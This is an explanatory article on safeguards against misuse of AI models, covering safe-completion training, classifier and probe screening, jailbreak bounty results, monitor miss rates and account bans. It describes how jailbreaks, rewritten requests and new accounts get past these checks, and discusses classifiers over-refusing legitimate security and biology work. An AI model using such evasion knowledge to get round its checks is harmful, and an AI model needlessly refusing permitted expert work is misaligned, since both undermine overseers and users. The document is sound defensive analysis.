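OpenAI multiplies the scores for helpfulness and safety, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0. A dangerous answer that gives the user everything they asked for scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would still get a reward of 1.

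Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. They also compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe overall on the others, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Reviewers who didn't know which model was which found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

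The team tested the models on another 620 biology requests. The two matched models were equally safe, and the one with the new training was more helpful. An AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are good evidence that safe completions serve honest users well, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the main test used ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The method also leaves the knowledge in the model and evaluates each answer separately, so someone might still piece together dangerous help from many acceptable answers.

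Other researchers are trying to make refusals more useful. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adding an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

### One model for the public and one for specialists

A developer that filters virology out of its training data still has customers who need that knowledge. Greenblatt proposed giving the public a model without it and giving verified researchers a guarded model that has it. Jailbreaking the public model then can't reveal facts the model never learned. Researchers have suggested several ways to provide the guarded model.

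| Design | How verified users get the knowledge | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | The developer trains a second model on all the documents | A second full training run |
| Further training (Rathi and Radford) | The developer trains a copy of the public model on the deleted material | Two models to run |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | The developer switches on extra parts of a single model | No tests at the size of the leading models |
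| Restricted library (O'Brien and colleagues) | The public model reads documents that only verified users can access | The model has to look up what it doesn't know |

Further training takes less compute than starting again because a filtered model regains much of the lost ability early on. Roland and colleagues' modules could save even more compute. Each module is a small group of weights added to the model for one sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model learns from them only part of the time or not at all. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of that knowledge.

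With four modules, each of which can be kept or removed, one training run produces 16 possible versions of a model. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. A related method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed knowledge better than filtering did when some training documents were mislabeled. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the modules, says the company has not used them in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

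Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, by contrast, are the same model with different safeguards, so the public version still has the dangerous knowledge, and a successful jailbreak could expose it.

Much of the burden of the two-model design falls on researchers. They have to prove who they are, and under Greenblatt's plan they would also pay more. A student or an independent scientist may struggle to qualify. Those who stay with the public model may also find it weaker in neighbouring fields, since Rathi and Radford's word-level filtering slightly lowered scores in biology as well as medicine.

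A filtered model can also mislead users. Rathi and Radford's sometimes answered health questions with mostly coherent but false claims, for instance that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Developers therefore still need to train the public model to refuse some questions. Word-level filtering made this training more effective. After the same refusal training, the model with the strictest word-level filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Even the better models had trouble telling one part of medicine from another, so a developer that filters out a whole field may find it hard to make the model refuse only the dangerous part.

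## Screening requests and answers as they pass

A developer can also add checks separate from the model, which may stop a dangerous answer even after a jailbreak gets past the model's training. Greenblatt's plan depended on such checks, but when he proposed it, nobody had publicly tested a system of this kind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published tests of their own systems, and Anthropic now relies on classifiers to sell its strongest models to the general public.

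### One request, step by step

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot why vaccine makers grow flu virus in hens' eggs. Before the model writes anything, an input classifier reads the question and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above the developer's threshold, the system steps in immediately. Otherwise the model begins its answer.

An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. Chat services display text as it is generated and can't take back what the user has already seen, so the classifier has to detect harmful answers early. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that probability gets too high.

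The system can release the answer, block it, or pass the request to a fallback model. The nursing student's question should go through, but it mentions growing a virus, so a strict classifier might flag it. If the developer lowers the threshold for flagging, the classifier will catch more attackers but also flag more harmless questions from nursing students.

### From a list of rules to a classifier

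*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains these classifiers from a list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules cover both forbidden content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as school chemistry and the names of common medicines. Without the rules on allowed content, a classifier might learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

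A language model without safety training then writes sample requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords the samples and combines them with known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors, not customers. They then train a language model on the whole collection to classify content as harmful or harmless. If they later change the rules, they can generate new samples and retrain the classifier.

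The weak point is that an AI model writes most of the examples, so they may differ from real text, as with Chen and colleagues' training-data filter. Tests with human attackers are therefore more informative than a high score on more AI-written examples.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants were offered up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

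None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. A software mistake had made one report seem to succeed completely by letting some text through after the output classifier flagged it.

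The prototype classifier also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and a classifier that refuses so many requests will stop many attacks for that reason alone.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for a model with only its safety training. Software generated those attempts, however. The human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version and never tried this one. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader set of rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

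The experiment also shows how much the classifiers add to refusal training. In a sample of the participants' prompts, about 16% of attacks succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

### Cheap checks first

Using almost a quarter more computing is a large expense for a company with millions of customers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this expense with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a better one that needs more. The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without the customer noticing, because a flag only leads to a second check.

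In the first cascade, the first classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that, so further savings required a first check that used even less compute.

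OpenAI's biology monitor also has two stages. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier checks whether content relates to biology, and a second classifier, which uses more computing, examines only what the first one flags. A biology student's homework would therefore always get the second check, which uses some of OpenAI's computing but need not affect the student. Cunningham and colleagues describe only the monitor's design, not how many dangerous requests it catches. The first stage of their own system looks for harmful content and jailbreak attempts rather than a topic.

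An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question. "Add another 200 grams and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous, and only the question shows which. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the exchange classifier made serious jailbreaks about half as common per attempt but used 50% more compute.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The cheapest check doesn't read the text at all. While a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and these contain information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

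probability of harm = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −1, then the sum is 1.5 and the probability is about 82%.

The probe reads activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

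Training a probe to work on unfinished answers is harder. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so even the innocent opening of a harmful exchange is labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the training so that the probe learns mainly from the passages it scores as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a high score on one odd word can't stop an answer.

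The final system combines a probe with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. A probe and a separate classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do, which makes combining them worthwhile even though each is imperfect.

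Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, each attacked by people looking for answers to eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
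| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system is much cheaper to run than the older pair. If the older pair added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as in Sharma and colleagues' test, the final system would add around 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary implies. The summary compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the researchers' own version of the older system refused 0.073%, and two of the final system's predecessors refused less than it does.

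The evidence that the final system is the hardest to jailbreak is also weak. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which doesn't show an improvement because the two-stage cascade's rate would have produced between one and two. They found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the bounty programme hadn't found one for the two-stage cascade either, and experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

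A jailbroken model may still give an attacker worse answers than it normally would. Two attacks on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduce performance less.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

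Harmful cyber requests are harder to screen than weapons questions because they are easier to confuse with harmless requests, such as everyday programming questions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models, for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the request, not the answer.

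A probe that works on short requests can fail on long ones. Programmers often paste in a whole code library, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The simplest probe averages its score over the entire text, so one dangerous sentence in a lot of harmless code barely changes the result. It missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe uses the highest average within any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed only 3%, even though they had trained it on short texts.

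This probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, missed the same share at over 10,000 times the cost. The probe missed more of the conversations that became malicious over several turns, 26% compared with Flash's 14%. A cascade that sent the least certain 8% of cases to Flash made fewer errors overall than either model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

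The probe and Flash were weakest against attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. The probe missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has still put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products, where even an imperfect check can stop careless attackers and costs almost nothing to run.

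### Why most alarms are false

All these systems can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a billion requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 950 of them. It also flags about a million harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

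In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a classifier caught every harmful request, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles the share, to about one in 530. Because real attacks are so rare, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they chose their thresholds.

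A developer may accept these odds if an alarm only blocks one answer. About 1,050 customers would lose an answer for every dangerous request the system stopped, which is annoying but probably worth it if the dangerous request concerned a biological weapon. Banning people, as Greenblatt proposed, requires further evidence, such as a person's judgement or a pattern across many requests, because a single alarm of this kind would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

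Human review quickly becomes expensive. At O'Gara's fifteen seconds per request, a reviewer would read for about four and a half hours to find one real case. That is affordable, but fifteen seconds is rarely enough to decide whether a technical question about virology is innocent. If a specialist needs ten minutes per request, finding one real case takes more than four working weeks. The classifier in the example would also send reviewers 0.1% of all requests, ten times the share Greenblatt proposed that people read on a developer's main service.

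A second automated check can reduce the number of alarms that specialists must review. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 900 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so one alarm in 12 is real, and a specialist finds a real case every two hours. But the system now misses almost 100 of 1,000 harmful requests instead of 50. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the harmless requests that the first check flagged are the ones the second is most likely to flag too.

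The share of alarms that are real also depends on who uses the service. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about half of the same classifier's alarms would be real. That favours Greenblatt's separate service for biology, provided that harmful requests are concentrated there. But a classifier would also flag more harmless requests on a service with many virologists, because many of those requests resemble harmful ones.

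### A weaker model for flagged requests

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user was told.

A fallback model makes false positives less harmful, because honest customers still get a useful answer, so a developer can flag more. But it protects people only if it can't help much with an attack. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, Anthropic argues that its classifiers intervened throughout its cyber tests, so an attacker would get nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already provides. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how much Opus 4.8 itself helps attackers.

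Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues' system refused, because one session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and alarms occurred at random, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests set off an alarm. The remaining difference is unsurprising because the Fable classifiers covered far more subjects.

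Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it rerouted most biology and chemistry requests, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because the model had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, the closely related Mythos 5 predicted better than specialised models how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic admitted that the rules were too broad, but said that waiting for better ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

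Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, about 85% fewer biology requests were flagged and passed to a fallback model, which was now Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. People could now ask Fable about their lab results or symptoms, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

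The cyber rules changed next. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Fable 5.1 uses the cascade design, with a probe that picks out cyber-related traffic and a language model that helps decide what to block. Anthropic trained it mostly on long tasks carried out by AI agents, which it considers the most likely route to widespread abuse. It also began letting all users search source code for flaws, while still blocking the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers. This rule favours defenders because attackers often lack the source code that a product's owner normally has.

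MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. The safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. It therefore knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless.

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the next version, describes the same arrangement. Flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Software companies that use the model through the API have to set up this fallback themselves, or their customers may get a refusal instead.

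### What researchers and security staff lost

A system can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse one group of users often. If virologists sent one request in 1,000, a system that refused half of their requests and nobody else's would have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caused more false alarms on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless science more often than a separate classifier did.

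Kramár and colleagues found that their preferred probe for cyber misuse wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming requests, but 6.7% of legitimate security questions that looked like attacks. The gap is partly due to their decision to give false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as much weight as false alarms on security questions. This weighting reduces false alarms for the large majority of customers but allows more of them for the small group whose work is to stop attacks.

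Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work to the weaker model, including incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. Defenders do this work after a break-in, when delay is harmful. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi also called the safeguards overeager and imprecise. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive tasks than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. Users still can't use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in closed-source products.

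Biologists were affected more, because even after the August revision Fable 5 rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better classifiers can only partly solve this, because some legitimate projects require the same work as dangerous ones. Developers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the components that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier that reads only the request can't tell who sent it, so these researchers depend on verified access to Mythos.

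The published figures don't measure how much research this delayed. An 85% drop in fallbacks helps patients asking about a blood test, but not a virologist whose questions all still go to Opus 5.

### Are harmful requests still caught?

A classifier can produce fewer false alarms because it has become more accurate or because it flags less. The 85% and 60% figures would look the same in either case, so interpreting them also requires a test of whether the classifier still catches dangerous requests.

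Outsiders tested the cyber classifiers before Fable 5's launch. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner, which Anthropic didn't name, sent single harmful requests, both plainly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

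Someone then reported a way to bypass the classifiers. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after suspending it in June, it said that the method had only got the model to do routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including several from competitors, could produce the same demonstration. It worked with the US government on a new classifier that blocks the method. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This should reveal some failures, but it can't show what share of harmful requests the classifiers miss.

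The evidence on the revisions comes mainly from Anthropic. For the August biology update, the company says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no catch rate. The outside experts' comments on the rules were not a test of the classifier. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that its cyber classifiers caught essentially everything in its own set of harmful examples. It also had outsiders test how well the cyber safeguards resist jailbreaks.

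An outside laboratory could check the catch rate much more directly. It could keep a private set of harmful and harmless requests, run them through the screening system before and after every revision, and publish how often the system misses harmful requests and blocks harmless ones, without revealing the requests. This would largely repeat what Anthropic's partner did for cyber before launch. It would be harder for biology because realistic harmful requests are dangerous to write and store, so a government institute would probably have to do it.

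## Finding and stopping misusers across many requests

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss a dangerous project made up of ordinary requests. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for routine price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. The manager also had Claude write briefings on how to get around European export controls, which would make the routine requests look suspicious to anyone who saw the whole account. Developers therefore monitor accounts as well as single exchanges, looking at what a user or a group of users has asked for over days or weeks.

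### From a flag to a ban

Account monitoring usually begins with software that scores conversations after they end. No customer is waiting for an answer, so the software can take longer than a real-time classifier and use earlier conversations too. Greenblatt suggested it might also use the reason the user gave for wanting access. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also learns of misuse from its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

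Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same person or group. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a search for weapons-related requests would have found one account and left the team with the other eight.

People read the most suspicious cases and decide whether to suspend the account, ban it or tell the police. Reviewers can fall behind, so Greenblatt proposed pausing users who have many requests waiting for review. He also suggested that staff read some randomly chosen requests, perhaps a few from every user, which could reveal misuse that all the monitors missed.

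The developer can use each case to find similar users. After investigating the drone team and several other weapons projects, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

### Why a monitor can miss most requests

Greenblatt's plan tolerates unreliable monitors because a single detection is enough for a ban. In his post for Redwood Research, he worked through an example. If the monitors catch each harmful request with probability p, and each request gives them an independent chance, then:

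chance of catching a user within n requests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the monitors have a 5% chance (p) of catching each request and a biological weapon takes 100 requests, the chance that they miss all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so they catch the attacker 99.4% of the time. If the attacker needs only ten requests, the monitors catch them 40% of the time. The argument therefore depends heavily on Greenblatt's guess that an attacker needs at least hundreds of answers.

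In the same example, staff read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. On a biology service with a million requests a day, that would be 1,000 requests. At ten minutes per request, reading them would take about 21 full-time specialists. Nearly all of these requests would come from honest users. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests, each with a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, has a 9.5% chance of setting off at least one.

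The developer can avoid most of these false alarms by waiting for several flags. If it investigates only users who collect at least three flags in 100 requests, it will investigate about one honest user in 6,600 and still catch 88% of attackers. A check that treats each exchange separately can't do this, because it doesn't count the user's earlier flags. But a virologist whose legitimate questions set off the monitors 5% of the time would be flagged as often as the attacker, so a person still has to read the requests.

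### Two hundred attackers, or one very good one

The result looks worse if many people try. If 200 attackers each have a 0.6% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%.

Greenblatt anticipated this objection and proposed a rule. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into people trying to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down its biology service or make the monitoring substantially more reliable. It could raise the price of the service to pay for more human review. If attackers came one after another, the fourth catch would trigger the rule, and the chance that anyone had escaped by then would be about 2%.

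A more serious weakness is the assumption that every request gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the attacker. An attacker who finds a way to hide a request's purpose from every monitor may be able to hide all later requests the same way. Suppose one attacker in ten can do this. The catch rate then falls to 0.9 × 99.4%, or about 89%, and it can never exceed 90%, however many requests the attackers send. With only ten attackers, the chance that at least one escapes rises from 6% to about 67%.

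The rule for tightening controls also becomes less useful. The chance that an attacker has escaped before the fourth catch rises from 2% to 36%, and the company can't count the attackers it doesn't notice. Greenblatt acknowledged that his plan would fail against a user who could consistently get past both the model and its monitors. He hoped the threat of a ban would keep people from practising enough to become that good.

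### Why cybercrime allows more misses

The harm from most cybercrime depends on its volume, so every request a developer stops helps, even if some criminals are never caught.

If monitors catch 5% of harmful requests, a criminal sends 20 requests on average before being caught. A thousand criminals would send about 20,000, well below the 100,000 that Greenblatt thought might be tolerable. Even if the monitors caught only 1%, the total would be about 100,000. But monitors that caught 1% of requests would miss more than a third of the attackers who needed 100 answers to build a biological weapon.

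This calculation assumes that banned criminals stay away and that bans take effect immediately. If each criminal returned four times under new accounts, the better monitors would also let through about 100,000 requests. An AI agent sending two requests a second would send 7,200 in the hour it might take a person to open the case. For cybercrime, software therefore has to be able to pause an account before anyone reviews it, and the developer has to accept that these pauses will sometimes interrupt honest security work.

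### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report describes five research projects that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform. Unlike the novices in the laboratory trial, the people involved were working scientists, and some appeared to have access to specialised laboratories or to the viruses.

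| Research | What brought it to light or linked it to other activity | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application | Later, help with editing research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Anthropic found an account used from a region it doesn't serve | Study planning, data analysis and editing |
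| How a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immune defences | Logins shared connections with a banned group of accounts | A complete draft of a grant application |
| Venom molecules that might relieve pain or cause paralysis | Use from an unsupported region | A database and software for improving the molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Use from an unsupported region | Help with research and progress reports |

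The chikungunya case shows that account monitoring can uncover activity that a classifier alone would miss. The classifier blocked all the exchanges about the grant application, but Anthropic's staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude.

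Anthropic discovered the bird flu researcher's use of Claude in May 2026. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the model over several weeks. If each message had carried an independent 5% chance of detection, almost nobody would have sent 200 without being caught. The comparison is rough because many of the messages may have been harmless, but the case suggests that requests don't provide independent chances of detection when monitors aren't looking for the kind of work involved.

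Anthropic's stronger classifiers limited the help this researcher received. All the exchanges were with two less capable models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. But in the smallpox-related case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Monitoring that needs weeks of evidence would be too slow to stop a project like this.

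The classifiers also let through most of the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. These scientists were instead studying new molecules that might become medicines or poisons.

### Why nobody could settle the intent

Research that makes a virus more dangerous can help scientists recognise a natural threat or develop a vaccine, but it can also help a weapons programme. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times reporter Volz quoted Jacob Klein of Anthropic on the chikungunya project: "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

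Even the researchers on a weapons project might not know its purpose. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If a modern programme worked the same way, a developer could interview a user, get honest answers and still not learn what the project was for.

The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. That is a warning sign, but a state programme might also keep them secret to protect a commercial discovery or stay ahead of foreign competitors.

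Anthropic could ban the accounts without settling the question, because the users had evaded its restrictions on access from certain regions. It gave this as the formal reason in the venom and toxin cases. It also told Volz that it preferred to err on the side of caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. The regional restrictions wouldn't give Anthropic a reason to ban a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country.

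Two outside experts reviewed the report before Anthropic published it. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

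Both went further than Anthropic, which does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger, so outsiders can't check which reading is right. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A link to such a state is therefore a reason to look more closely but weak evidence of a weapons project.

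### Banned users come back

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the network that had hidden its users' location. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform under new identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through services with zero data retention.

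An attacker may keep using the model after a ban by opening another account, although Greenblatt's arithmetic assumes that a ban ends the misuse. If monitors catch 5% of harmful requests, an account lasts 20 harmful requests on average, so an attacker who needs 100 could get them with about five accounts. Bans work much better if a second account is hard to get, which is why Greenblatt wanted identity checks on his biology service. He would also consider suing banned users for breach of contract and temporarily banning their close associates, but a developer can do neither unless it knows who the user is.

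Some groups have far more than five accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned the accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second set.

Resellers create a different problem because one account can send requests from many people. The account behind the smallpox-related application served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. A monitor that adds up flags on such an account might mistake several harmless people for one suspicious user, or miss one dangerous project among everyone else's work.

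If an attacker uses a stolen key, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, the developer has to spot a change in how the key is used, and a ban also cuts off the key's owner.

A ban also cannot take back help the user has already received. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

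### Thirty days of records

Finding patterns of misuse across weeks requires records. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required customers on every platform to accept 30-day storage of their prompts and the models' answers. The records can be kept longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it.

The rule overrode existing zero data retention agreements, and Forrester told business customers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that they could not opt out. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies such as Microsoft restricted their own use of the models, and that regulated businesses, including banks, health care providers and law firms, could not adopt them.

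Anthropic argued that it needed the records partly because attackers had stolen business customers' credentials and such thefts were hard to detect without seeing the traffic. This is a good reason to monitor even companies that the developer trusts. But Anthropic learned from discussions with more than 100 businesses that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under those terms.

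In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring continues, but the records are kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. The customer can use its own encryption keys and decide who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic planned to phase in the system from that autumn and let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention in the meantime.

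In November, Anthropic still listed 30 days as the default for all its Fable and Mythos models, including the new 5.2 versions, so Willing's headline overstates the change by saying the requirement was dropped. The temporary exception covers eligible customers' own internal applications, although some products built on Claude may also offer it to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exception in response to misuse.

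Letting customers hold the records should work well against a thief who has stolen a company's key, since the company has a strong incentive to find the thief. It offers less protection if the customer is running the attack or earning money from people who are. In those cases, protection depends largely on how carefully Anthropic chooses which customers are eligible and on what the automated monitoring can do without the customer's cooperation.

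Under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice that an account has collected 50 flags in a month. But without the text of the conversations, its staff can't tell whether the flags came from a weapons project or a vaccine laboratory.

The 30-day rule also has a large gap because it covers only the Fable and Mythos models. The users in all five biology cases relied on other Claude models. The rule does not cover Opus 5, which drafted the smallpox-related application, so a customer with a zero data retention agreement can still use a model capable of substantial scientific work without leaving a record of the conversation.

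A 30-day window may be too short for some projects. The toxin researcher wrote progress reports every quarter, so the window would normally contain at most one of them. Software can flag an early report and staff can preserve it for an investigation, but only if the report already looks suspicious.

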